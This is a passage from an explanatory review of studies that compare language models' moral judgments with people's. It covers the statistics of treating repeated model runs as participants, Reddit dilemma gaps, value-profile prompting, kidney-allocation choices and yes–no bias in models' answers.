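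People also suspected Bauer of a stronger wish to harm others after the newspaper disclosure (rated 3.68) than after silence (2.06). GPT-4o's ratings were 1.76 for the disclosure and 1.61 for silence.

### Why rescaling does not remove the difference

Suppose a researcher replaces each model rating x with a + bx. The constant a shifts the ratings for silence and for reporting equally, so the change between them is multiplied by b. The multiplier b would have to be almost zero to turn GPT-4o's change of +2.60 for helping others into people's −0.01. The model's answers would then have almost no effect on the converted ratings, which would be nearly the same whatever Bauer did.

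A single conversion for all the questions fails more obviously. To match the human changes, GPT-4o's changes would have to be multiplied by 0.54 for character, 0.70 for duty and 1.10 for benefiting oneself. For harming others, the multiplier would have to be negative, because people's ratings went up and the model's went down. A difference in how people and models use a six-point scale might explain the first three multipliers, but not the negative one.

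The link between motives and character also differed between people and models. Among people who gave the same ratings for the other motives, those who rated Bauer's wish to harm others one point higher rated Bauer's character about 0.14 points lower. For most models, the corresponding figure was between 0.07 points lower and 0.01 points higher. The difference from people was statistically significant for four of the five models. Wu and Dreher caution that many model ratings were at the top of the scale, which can distort such estimates. For example, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the maximum on every duty statement whenever Bauer reported internally or to the authorities. People and models also rated motives and character in the same response, so the ratings do not establish that either judged Bauer's motives before Bauer's character.

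These results come from one story, and nobody yet knows how many others would produce the same pattern. A researcher could use the models to learn roughly which form of reporting people admire most, but would be misled about why people distrust whistleblowers, because four of the models largely left out that suspicion.

### Personas of different ages

Wu and Dreher assigned each run the persona of a member of the German public with a stated age and gender. Some personas were also students. They chose the personas to resemble each human sample. The larger sample was older (mean age 49, compared with 34) and had a smaller share of students (6%, compared with 30%).

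The personas made little difference. Increasing the persona's age by 15.7 years, the age gap between the human samples, changed a model's motive ratings by at most 0.22 points and usually by less than 0.10. Making the persona a student had a similarly small effect. The models also did not reproduce the main difference between the two human samples. The larger sample rated Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower than the smaller one, while the models' ratings changed by −0.06 to +0.07 when they received the larger sample's personas and wording.

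The study can't show that the models ignore age where people do not. The two human samples differed in age, recruitment and the wording of the story, and any of these could account for the 0.34-point difference. The published human data also lack each participant's age, so there is no way to check whether older and younger people within a sample judged Bauer differently. If they did not, the models' nearly identical answers for both age groups were correct.

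## Repeated runs treated as a sample of participants

Wu and Dreher compared hundreds of runs of each model with samples of people, and many other studies do the same. A researcher gives the text of a published experiment to a model hundreds of times, records each answer as if it came from a new participant, and repeats the original paper's statistical tests. Those tests assume that the answers are independent draws from the population the experiment is about. Runs of one model on one prompt are independent draws from that model's distribution of answers to the prompt, so the tests can be calculated correctly and still describe the wrong population.

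### Many Labs 2 with GPT-3.5

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) tested the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a multinational project that repeated 28 psychology studies with new participants. They ran each study about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. They left out the other 14 studies, which relied on things like pictures, handwriting or comparisons between countries.

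They could analyse only eight of the 14 studies. Three of those eight reproduced the original finding with the model, compared with four when Many Labs 2 tested people. A difference of one study is weak evidence that the model does worse than a new group of participants.

In the other six studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a question the analysis depended on. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion almost as if they had one correct answer, like 2 + 2. The table shows some examples.

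| Question | People in Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people? | 17% yes | 0% yes |
| How much blame does a chairman deserve for a profitable programme that harms the environment? | 49% chose the maximum | 100% chose the maximum |
| Would you let a supermarket use footage of you in a commercial? | 54% yes | 99.7% yes |
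| Would you rather have a kiss from your favourite film star or $50? | 51% kiss | 100% kiss |

People approve of diverting a trolley onto one person more often than they approve of pushing a man in front of it. In the trolley study, GPT-3.5 had the same tendency, approving of diverting the trolley in 36% of runs and of pushing the man in none. Because its answers about pushing did not vary, Park and colleagues could not calculate the statistic they had planned.

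Some of the uniform answers depended on the order of the options. When the chairman's programme happened to help the environment, the model answered that he deserved "a lot of praise" in 99.2% of 520 runs. With the options reversed, it answered "no praise" in 96.3% of another 520 runs. Six of the nine uniform answers stayed the same when the options were reversed, including the one about pushing the man. That answer also didn't change in any of the 982 runs that began with a randomly chosen persona, such as a black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree.

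### Later models

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight experiments with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, usually with 100 runs per model. One used the chairman story. In the original study, 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally, and 23% said he helped it intentionally. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 answered in every run that the harm was intentional and the help was not.

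GPT-4 also described its politics as moderate in every run, regardless of the order of the options. GPT-3.5 had chosen "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs, and "strongly liberal" in 99.3% when Park and colleagues reversed the scale. GPT-4 was less sensitive to order on this question, but its answers were just as uniform.

The models' answers varied more on other questions. When they judged whether someone had broken a rule, the standard deviation of their ratings within each version of the story averaged 1.36, close to 1.58 for people. On a questionnaire about moral values, Gemini Pro's answers varied more than people's (1.59 against 1.23), but its average answers had a correlation of only 0.57 with people's, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for the other three models. A model's answers can therefore vary a lot between runs without resembling people's more closely.

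One of the eight experiments, on causation, tested whether breaking a rule changes how much someone seems to have caused an outcome, both when the outcome needs two people's actions and when either action is enough. Using four stories, this makes 16 versions. If each run covers one version, 100 runs give about six answers per version, which is enough if the model gives the same answer every time but very few if its answers vary.

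*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) is a more recent example. The question in its pilot study was whether a man was less likely, equally likely or more likely to be a doctor than a woman when both had performed surgery. Of 199 people, 93% chose the egalitarian answer, "equally likely". All 210 runs of GPT-4o and all 210 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same answer at a temperature of 1.

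The next task was to rate a person who had said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. Claude gave this person the lowest possible score on all four scales in 99.5% of runs, while 28% of people did the same. The researchers had planned to use t-tests but switched their main analysis to rank-based tests because the ratings were so far from a normal distribution. In a later experiment, even a rank test was impossible for Claude's ratings on two of the scales, because all 840 runs gave a rating of 1.

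Models released in 2026 still tend to converge when many answers are acceptable. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave prompts such as "Name a tree" eight times each to 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, from more than twenty laboratories. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to that prompt. The models' pooled answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data. Naming a tree differs greatly from judging blame, but the result is a reason to be wary of substituting many models for many people.

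The newer evidence on Many Labs 2 itself is preliminary. Wong and Maier's *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling* reports pilot results from several models, which were consistent with people's results in 7.7% of studies with plain prompts and 37.5% with personas.

### Why the effects look so large

A much larger replication found better agreement. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) gave 156 experiments from psychology and management to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions. A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes, such as people calling someone a cause more often if that person broke a rule. An interaction occurs when the size of that difference depends on another factor, such as whether the outcome also needed someone else's action.

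The gap was wider in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), a test of 133 published findings about media. The simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, partly because detecting them takes larger samples, so the lower rate is not entirely due to the models.

Even when the models reproduced a finding, its size was often wrong. Cui and colleagues compared effects using Fisher's z, which for a correlation r is

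z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

The models' values were about two to three times people's. At that ratio, a correlation of 0.20 among people would be 0.38 to 0.54 among model runs.

Low variation between runs can inflate an effect even if the model's average answers change exactly as much as people's. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation s within the groups:

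d = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / s.

In Almeida and colleagues' version of the chairman story, the standard deviation of the blame ratings was 1.32 for people and averaged 0.30 for the models. If a change to the story moved the average blame rating by one point for both people and models, the effect size d would be 0.76 for people and 3.3 for the models.

Some published effect sizes are even more extreme. People tend to see an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat, with a d of 0.78 in Many Labs 2, compared with 9.25 for GPT-3.5. Almeida and colleagues tested how much learning that an action ended badly changes judgments of it. The largest d among people was 0.83, while the models' significant effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Reporting the change in scale points alongside d shows whether the model's answers moved further than people's or only varied less.

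Cui and colleagues also found that when the original study had reported no significant effect, the models produced one 68% to 83% of the time. They suggest that this could reflect less noisy data, but warn that the models may be overestimating effects. Some of the original studies may also have had too few participants to detect a real effect. But much of what counts as noise in a human experiment is disagreement between people. If a model leaves out that disagreement, its narrow confidence intervals don't make it a more precise measure of people.

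### What varies between runs

Runs of the same prompt differ mainly because the model samples tokens randomly, and researchers can partly control this decoding noise by setting the temperature. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.2 because its answers varied so little at the default. They chose 0.95 for Gemini Pro and 0.85 for the other two models after a few trials. These choices affect the standard deviation, and therefore every t-test and every d. Parikh adds that the companies hosting models don't all apply the requested temperature the same way.

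There is still an argument for treating the runs as a population, because a model trained to predict text by millions of writers might learn how often people give each answer. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would then reproduce those shares. Almeida and colleagues compare the distribution of a model's answers with that of a group of people. However, chat models go through further training that can narrow their answers. Parikh examined open models at successive stages of this training and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, caused the largest shift towards the most common answers.

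Even if a model's runs gave each answer as often as people do, the runs would not be equivalent to participants. A person who answers two stories brings the same values to both, but nothing connects the 57th run on one story with the 57th run on another. If a model answers a whole questionnaire in one run, its answers are connected because the earlier ones become part of the prompt for the later ones. Park and colleagues saw this kind of effect in GPT-3.5. When the model had just called itself strongly liberal, its answers about moral values moved slightly towards those of human liberals, but they were still closest to those of conservatives or moderates, depending on the measure of distance.

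### How many observations are in 1,000 runs?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model judges a dilemma across different wordings. They write 10 wordings and run each 100 times. The 100 runs of one wording are all affected by that wording's peculiarities, so they give less information about the model's general judgment than one run of each of 100 different wordings would.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people from one household or village. Let n be the number of answers in one cluster, here the runs of one wording, and let r now be the correlation between two answers from the same cluster. This r is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. If σ² is the variance of a single answer, the variance of the cluster's average is

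(σ² / n) · [1 + (n − 1)r].

For independent answers it would be σ² / n. The cluster is therefore worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers, which is its effective sample size. With 100 runs and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 2. The 10 wordings together are worth about 20 answers, although the spreadsheet has 1,000 rows.

The table shows other ways to divide 1,000 runs, with the same correlation of 0.5.

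| Wordings | Runs of each | Effective size per wording | Total effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

The effective sample size from one wording cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here, however many runs there are. Adding wordings therefore increases the effective sample size far more than adding runs. If wording made no difference, r would be zero and all 1,000 runs would count in full.

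The correlation can be very high. On the question about praising the chairman, the answer was "a lot of praise" in 516 of 520 runs with one order of options and 18 of 520 with the other. Treating the two orders as clusters gives a correlation of about 0.96, so the 1,040 runs carry about as much information as two independent answers. Two clusters are too few for a precise estimate, but a study with a single wording cannot estimate the correlation at all, and neither set of 520 runs alone would have revealed the problem.

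The effective size also does not measure how many people the runs represent. The 20 answers in the example are 20 observations of one model across possible wordings.

### P-values that depend on the number of runs

Suppose a small change to a story raises a model's average rating from 4.0 to 4.1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both versions. The table gives the result of a standard two-sided test that treats every run as independent.

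| Runs per version | Difference | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.24 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 7.07 | about 10⁻¹² |

The model and the difference are the same in every row. P-values also shrink with more human participants, but each new participant adds information about the population, while another run adds information only about the model's probabilities for those two texts. Extra runs also cost almost nothing, unlike extra participants. Two different texts almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so with enough runs nearly any change to a story becomes statistically significant.

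Now suppose each version had its own 10 wordings, and runs of the same wording had a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size could not exceed 20 per version, so even with a million runs, a difference of 0.1 would give a z below 0.32 and a p-value above 0.75. If the researcher used the same 10 wordings for both versions, some of the effects of wording would cancel out. The researcher could then compare the versions within each wording and treat the 10 differences as the data.

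An effect can also have a tiny p-value and be in the wrong direction. In one Many Labs 2 study, people thought a teacher was slightly more likely to call on a student who had not prepared for class (d = 0.18). GPT-3.5 gave the opposite result (d = −2.49, 95% interval −2.68 to −2.29). The interval is narrow because there were so many runs, and it excludes the human result.

Wu and Dreher checked whether their findings depended on the number of runs by repeatedly drawing subsets of runs that matched the human sample size. The link between a suspected wish to harm and character ratings was weaker in the models than in people, and this difference stayed significant in more than 99% of the subsets for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, 75% for Llama-3.1-8B and 59% for GPT-4o. Matching the sample sizes removes the advantage of having more runs, but the runs in each subset still come from one model.

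### Three readings of a run

The valid analysis depends on what each run is meant to represent. The table applies three interpretations of a run to Claude's 210 identical answers about the surgeons.

| A run is | What the sample represents | What 210 identical answers show |
|---|---|---|
| A participant | A population of people | The population differs from the 199 real participants (p < 0.001) |
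| A reading of one respondent | One model's answer to one question | The model gives the majority answer |
| A draw from a deployed system | The replies to this prompt | Other answers make up less than about 1.4% of replies |

If each run counts as a participant, the tests from the original experiment apply. Vitali and Banaji used a chi-square test this way and got a value of 13.24. But the test assumes that runs vary as people do, both in the shares of each answer and in how one person's answers relate to each other, and that needs evidence. Their result undermines the assumption, because all 210 runs gave the same answer, while about 14 of the 199 people gave a different one.

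If the runs are repeated readings of one respondent, the researcher should average them for each story, then analyse the averages. More runs make each average more precise, but the sample size for a claim about moral judgment in general is the number of stories. A single question about surgeons gives a sample of one and no useful p-value. In a set of Reddit dilemmas, each dilemma would count once, however many times the model answered it. A researcher can then calculate the average gap or the correlation between the model's judgments and people's across the dilemmas, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling dilemmas instead of runs.

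If the study is about a deployed system's output, repeated runs of that system are a sample of what is being studied. The 1.4% in the table is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval, calculated by solving (1 − p)²¹⁰ = 0.05 for the share p of other answers. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot gives a particular verdict can use this calculation if it tests the same model version, instructions and temperature that its users get. The limit applies only to the prompt tested. To estimate how often the verdict appears in use, the company would have to sample the questions that users send and treat the runs of each question as a cluster.

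## Everyday dilemmas on which people disagree

The Moral Dilemma Dataset tests models on the kind of personal conflict people bring to chatbots. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built it from posts on the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where users describe something they did and commenters judge it. In one post, the writer's brother asks for help paying for graduate school. The writer could afford to help but has two children. Some commenters think family comes first, while others think the writer owes more to the children.

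The dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. For each human judgment, the researchers ran the model once and asked whether the main actor's behaviour was morally acceptable or unacceptable, and why. The score is the absolute difference between the share of commenters who judged the behaviour acceptable and the share of model runs that did. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) posted an earlier version under the same title with the same main results. The 2026 version adds a test on new dilemmas and several checks.

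The table shows the average gap for some of the models and methods.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Personas based on users' stated age and gender | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Personas inferred from users' other comments | 0.33 | 0.27 |
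| Panel of models | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The demographic personas did no better than the plain OpenAI models. The panel, which used a randomly chosen model for each run, did slightly better than any single model. Averaging alone may explain this, as with MoCa's personas.

The gap also depended on how much people agreed. The models matched people well when at least 90% of commenters gave the same verdict. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap was about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.31 for the panel. If people are split evenly, a gap of 0.34 means the model gives one of the two answers in about 84% of its runs.

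### How small could the gap be?

Even a perfect simulator of the commenters would not have a gap of zero, because both shares come from small samples. Suppose two groups of n people come from a population in which a share p would answer "acceptable". The difference between the two groups' shares has a standard deviation of √[2p(1 − p)/n]. For a roughly normal distribution, the average absolute difference is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation, which gives

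expected gap ≈ 2√[p(1 − p) / (πn)].

With p = 0.5 and n = 32, the noise floor is 0.10. The next table gives the noise floor for each consensus level, using the midpoint of each range. It also shows the gaps for a program that always predicts the majority answer and one that always predicts a 50–50 split.

| Consensus level | Two groups of 32 people | Always the majority answer | Always 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
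| 0.5–0.6 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 50–50 program does better than a second group of people in the first row because that row contains only dilemmas on which the commenters split almost evenly, and the program's share has no sampling noise.

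The averages in the last row weight the five consensus levels equally because the dataset has 323 or 324 dilemmas at each level. On average, the best single models did about as well as a program that ignores the dilemma and always predicts an even split. Unlike that program, the models had small gaps where people agree and large ones where they don't, so the breakdown by consensus level is much more informative than the average. It isn't clear why the levels are so even, since nothing in the published procedure selects for balance. An average over posts as they appear on the forum could be quite different.

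The table also explains part of the effect of temperature. A model that gives the same answer in every run cannot have an average gap below 0.25, even if it always picks the majority's answer. Raising the temperature can therefore reduce the gap by adding random variation, without making the model better at identifying which dilemmas divide people.

Researchers can remove the noise from the squared gap. If p̂ and q̂ are the observed shares from n people and m runs, an unbiased estimate of the true squared gap is

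(p̂ − q̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) − q̂(1 − q̂)/(m − 1).

This can be negative for a single dilemma, but its average over many dilemmas is close to zero for a perfect simulator.

### What the commenters' shares represent

The noise floor is correct only if the 32 judgments are independent. Commenters on the forum can read earlier replies, and some may go along with them or stay silent because someone has already made their point. By the formula for clustered answers, if comments on the same post had a correlation of just 0.05, 32 of them would provide only as much information as about 13 independent ones. Two groups of 32 such comments from an evenly split population would differ by 0.16 on average instead of 0.10.

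The commenters are also self-selected. Russo and colleagues note that the forum favours people comfortable discussing personal matters in public, and that an English-language forum probably reflects Western norms. The shares describe the people who replied to a post, a narrower group than the forum's readers and much narrower than the public.

The forum has five verdicts, but the dataset keeps only the two that say the writer is or isn't at fault. It drops the verdicts that everyone is at fault, that nobody is, and that the post lacks information. These made up only 1.4% of comments, so dropping them can't have changed most shares by much, but they may be more common on the divided dilemmas. For the two remaining verdicts, the earlier version of the paper gives 63% "not at fault" and 27% "at fault", and the later version reverses the figures. Readers would need to know which version is right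 to tell whether models are more lenient than the commenters.

Finally, the commenters read the original posts, while the models read neutral, third-person retellings written by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each retelling still looked like a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. They did this to make memorised verdicts less useful and to stop models from siding with the narrator. Models did side with the narrator on the original posts, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence between models and people was 0.12 when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator, but more than 0.35 when over 90% opposed the narrator. After the retelling, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14. Li et al. (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, likewise found that five models were more lenient than people on 847 posts from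 the same forum.

To check that the retellings kept the meaning, the researchers asked one group factual questions about the originals and another group about the retellings. Between 86% and 92% of answers about the retellings matched the most common answer about the originals. But people who agree on the facts of a story can still judge it differently when the narrator's tone is gone. In one retelling, a 16-year-old cashier breaks a rule she didn't know about, and her older sister, who is also her supervisor, writes her up. A model asked to judge "the main actor" could reasonably pick either sister, but the commenters knew who had written the post. Asking new participants to judge the retellings would show how much of the gap comes from such changes.

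### Values in the explanations

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave. They used a language model trained to identify values to extract 3,783 distinct expressions, such as "emotional well-being of your brother", from the explanations. The researchers grouped these by similarity into 73 clusters, had GPT-4o-mini name and tidy them, and asked five people to revise the result. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values.

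People and models mostly named the same values, and their top tens had nine values in common. But the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all their mentions of values, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

The difference was smaller within single dilemmas. The researchers measured how varied the values in the explanations were by normalised entropy, which is 0 if every explanation mentions the same value and 1 if all the values are equally common. Normalised entropy averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models.

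Some of this difference may come from wording. Thirty-two commenters phrase the same concern in many ways, and a classifier may assign those phrasings to different values, while a model repeats the same words. The original clusters overlapped heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the boundary between values such as "care" and "compassion" is partly arbitrary. Merging similar values would test whether the result depends on these boundaries.

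The explanations contain information that the verdicts lack. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the reasons that people and models selected from fixed categories, and found systematic differences even for the models that most often matched the majority label. People and models may also have quite different reasons when the absolute gap between them is zero.

### Dynamic Moral Profiling

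Russo and colleagues tried to reduce both differences with a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. It has four steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human explanations. Call these overall shares G₀.
2. For each topic t, such as family or work, fit a set of shares Gₜ using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to 1. It is written Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀), where a larger α keeps the topic closer to the overall shares. The researchers set α to 10.
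3. For each human judgment of a dilemma, draw a profile of values from that topic's shares and give them weights that add up to 1.
4. Run the model once with each profile, telling it to judge the dilemma according to those weights.

In the graduate school dilemma, one profile might give most weight to family and another to autonomy. The first would probably lead the model to condemn the refusal to pay, and the second to accept it. The profiles do not contain the commenters' verdicts, so any improvement in the shares must come from how the model applies the values.

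The average gap was 8 percentage points, down from 22 for the panel, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Profiles based on the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement. This suggests that varying the prompt isn't enough by itself, although profiles built from values chosen at random from the list of 60 would be a stricter control.

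The method appears to simulate the commenters almost perfectly, since an average gap of 8 points is about what sampling noise alone would produce, but there are reasons to doubt this. On an evenly split dilemma, the share from 32 independent runs would differ from the commenters' observed share by 7 points on average, even if the model's underlying probability matched that share exactly. This is more than the reported 5 points. The researchers repeated some experiments with ten random seeds, and pooling those runs before calculating the gap could explain the lower figure, but the paper does not describe doing so.

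The results also depend heavily on α. The average gap was 18.2 points with α = 1, 13.7 with 5, 8.0 with 10, 11.6 with 20 and 14.2 with 50. This is surprising if the topic shares were fitted in the usual way. With n mentions of values in a topic, nₖ of them of value k, the fitted share would be

(αgₖ + nₖ) / (α + n),

where gₖ is the value's overall share. With 1,000 mentions, raising α from 1 to 50 would increase the weight on the overall shares only from 0.1% to 5%, which should barely change the profiles. If the researchers instead drew each topic's shares at random around G₀, α would matter a lot, but the shares would not reflect what people said about that topic.

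The fairest figure comes from 300 other dilemmas from the forum that were not used to build the list of values. On these, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, which is still a large improvement (54.2%). The method requires no retraining, but it does require explanations from the population it is meant to represent, and the test covers only one forum.

### One kidney and two patients

The forum's dilemmas differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why a model's judgments differ from people's on the ones where people disagree. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler choices from earlier experiments with people. Two patients need the only available kidney, and the participant reads a few facts about each patient and chooses who gets it.

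In one set of 14 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents, an average of 17.3% of people chose the less popular patient. When eight models were each run 60 times, they departed from their own most common choice in an average of 0.2% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model.

Another experiment separated clear cases from contested ones. When one patient was better off on every relevant attribute, over 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When the attributes conflicted, most models often preferred the patient whom most people rejected. For example, the models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list.

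An absolute gap combines two kinds of error. A model that always chooses the patient most people prefer only lacks variation, which a higher temperature or a panel might help correct. A model that always chooses the other patient has the wrong priorities, and more randomness would bring its shares closer to people's without correcting those priorities. Reporting how often the model's most common answer matches the majority's at each consensus level would distinguish the two errors.

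Participants could also flip a coin instead of choosing. People did so in most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did, even when the option read "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Questions that only ask whether an action is acceptable or unacceptable cannot show this difference, because people who firmly disagree and people who are all undecided can produce the same split in answers.

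Training on people's decisions improved models' predictions of what people chose more than their predictions of when people were undecided. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of the choices before fine-tuning and 77% after, about the same as a simple decision tree. When coin flips were allowed, the models learned to use them, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A model can therefore flip coins about as often as people do without flipping them in the same cases.

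### Three aims for a model when people disagree

Whether a large gap matters depends on what the model is for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three aims, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), sets out the evidence required for each. The table applies the three aims to the graduate school dilemma.

| Aim | What the model would do | What to measure |
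|---|---|---|
| Cover the range of views (Overton pluralism) | Explain the case for paying and the case for refusing in one reply | Whether the reply includes the views people hold and no invented ones |
| Answer for a named group or perspective (steerable pluralism) | Answer as, say, someone who puts family first | Whether the answer matches evidence about that group or perspective |
| Reproduce the shares (distributional pluralism) | Answer "acceptable" in 60% of runs if 60% of people do | The distance between the two distributions |

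The absolute gap tests only the last aim. A single reply that sets out both sides fairly has no share to compare, and labelling it as one side or the other would discard the balance that makes it useful. A model that reproduces a 60–40 split perfectly does what a simulated survey requires, but it advises users poorly, because it tells four in ten that the behaviour is wrong and the rest that it is fine, without telling any of them that people disagree.

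Russo and colleagues tested a version of their method for the first aim that combines several value profiles into one reply. One hundred participants each compared combined replies with ordinary ones on five dilemmas. They rated the combined replies as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale). They preferred them overall in 51.6% of comparisons (258 of 500), which is little evidence of a preference either way. The paper reports this result as significant (p = 0.032), but an ordinary binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.5.

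A model can match the overall shares and still be wrong about particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the groups still produces the correct overall share of 50%, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. The Reddit study used age and gender personas only to improve the overall match and did not compare each persona's answers with those of commenters of that age and gender.

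### Training for the shares

A model's answers can fail to match how people split on a dilemma, either because its estimate of the split is wrong or because it can't reproduce the split across repeated runs even when its estimate is right. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) addresses the second problem. For example, a model might correctly estimate that 60% of people find an act acceptable, but answer "acceptable" on every run.

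Ordinary reinforcement learning does not fix this easily, because it rewards individual answers, and a single answer cannot match a target such as 60% "acceptable". A common method draws a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the score measures how well the whole group matches the target, every answer gets the same score, so none is above average and the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues instead score each answer by whether the group contains too many or too few of its kind. If the target is 60% "acceptable" and the group has 80%, their method penalises the "acceptable" answers and rewards the others. This training brought the model's answers substantially closer to target distributions it had not seen before. *MaD-RL* (2026) uses a related method to fit a chosen distribution while also rewarding success at a task.

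Other researchers train models directly on the target probabilities. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) does this for known mathematical distributions, and *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) does it for the survey answers of people with different backgrounds. Training on survey data can also teach a model how people's answers are divided. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on the answer shares for US opinion questions. On questions not used in training, the average distance between the model's distribution and people's was 0.13, down from 0.22 before this training. Adjusting the original model's temperature to a single setting for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17.

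Training on answers from a quiz show damaged the model's creative abilities. The gains carried over to other topics only when opinions on them were related to those in the training data. A model trained on Reddit verdicts about family disputes would therefore need fresh human data before anyone relied on its estimates of how opinion divides on a different kind of dilemma, such as who should get a kidney.

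## The same dilemma in different words and answer formats

Most of the studies so far gave a model each story in only one wording and with one answer format. Russo and colleagues, for example, used a single retelling of each Reddit post and asked only whether the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. If a different retelling or a different pair of answers would have changed the model's verdict, part of the measured gap between the model and people comes from the prompt.

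### A pull towards "no" and towards doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models to advise on realistic dilemmas or to answer as a person would. The first of their four studies compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample. It used 22 dilemmas, 13 between a moral rule and a better outcome and 9 between self-interest and the common good (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The second study, with 474 people, reworded dilemmas to reverse the question. The third, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

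Reversing a question shows whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a model says yes to "Do you quit?" in 20% of runs and yes to "Do you stay?" in 50%. It quits in 20% of runs when asked the first question, but in 50% when asked the second, because it says no to staying in the other half. This difference of 30 percentage points is a yes–no bias, here towards "no". On the Reddit dilemmas, the difference averaged 4.6 points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

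A bias of 33.7 points can reverse a majority label. If a model's support for an act averages 60% across the two questions, that bias means 77% support with one question and 43% with the other. With a bias of 4.6 points, support would be 62% and 58%, and the label would stay the same.

Omission bias is a preference for whichever option involves doing nothing. In most yes–no questions about an act, "no" also means doing nothing, so omission bias adds to any bias towards answering "no". Averaging over "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?" removes the bias towards "no", but staying is still the inactive choice in both. To measure omission bias, a researcher also needs stories in which the same kind of moral choice requires action. The models chose to help others about half the time when helping meant taking action, and 99.25% of the time on average when it meant leaving things as they were. People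 helped about half the time in both cases.

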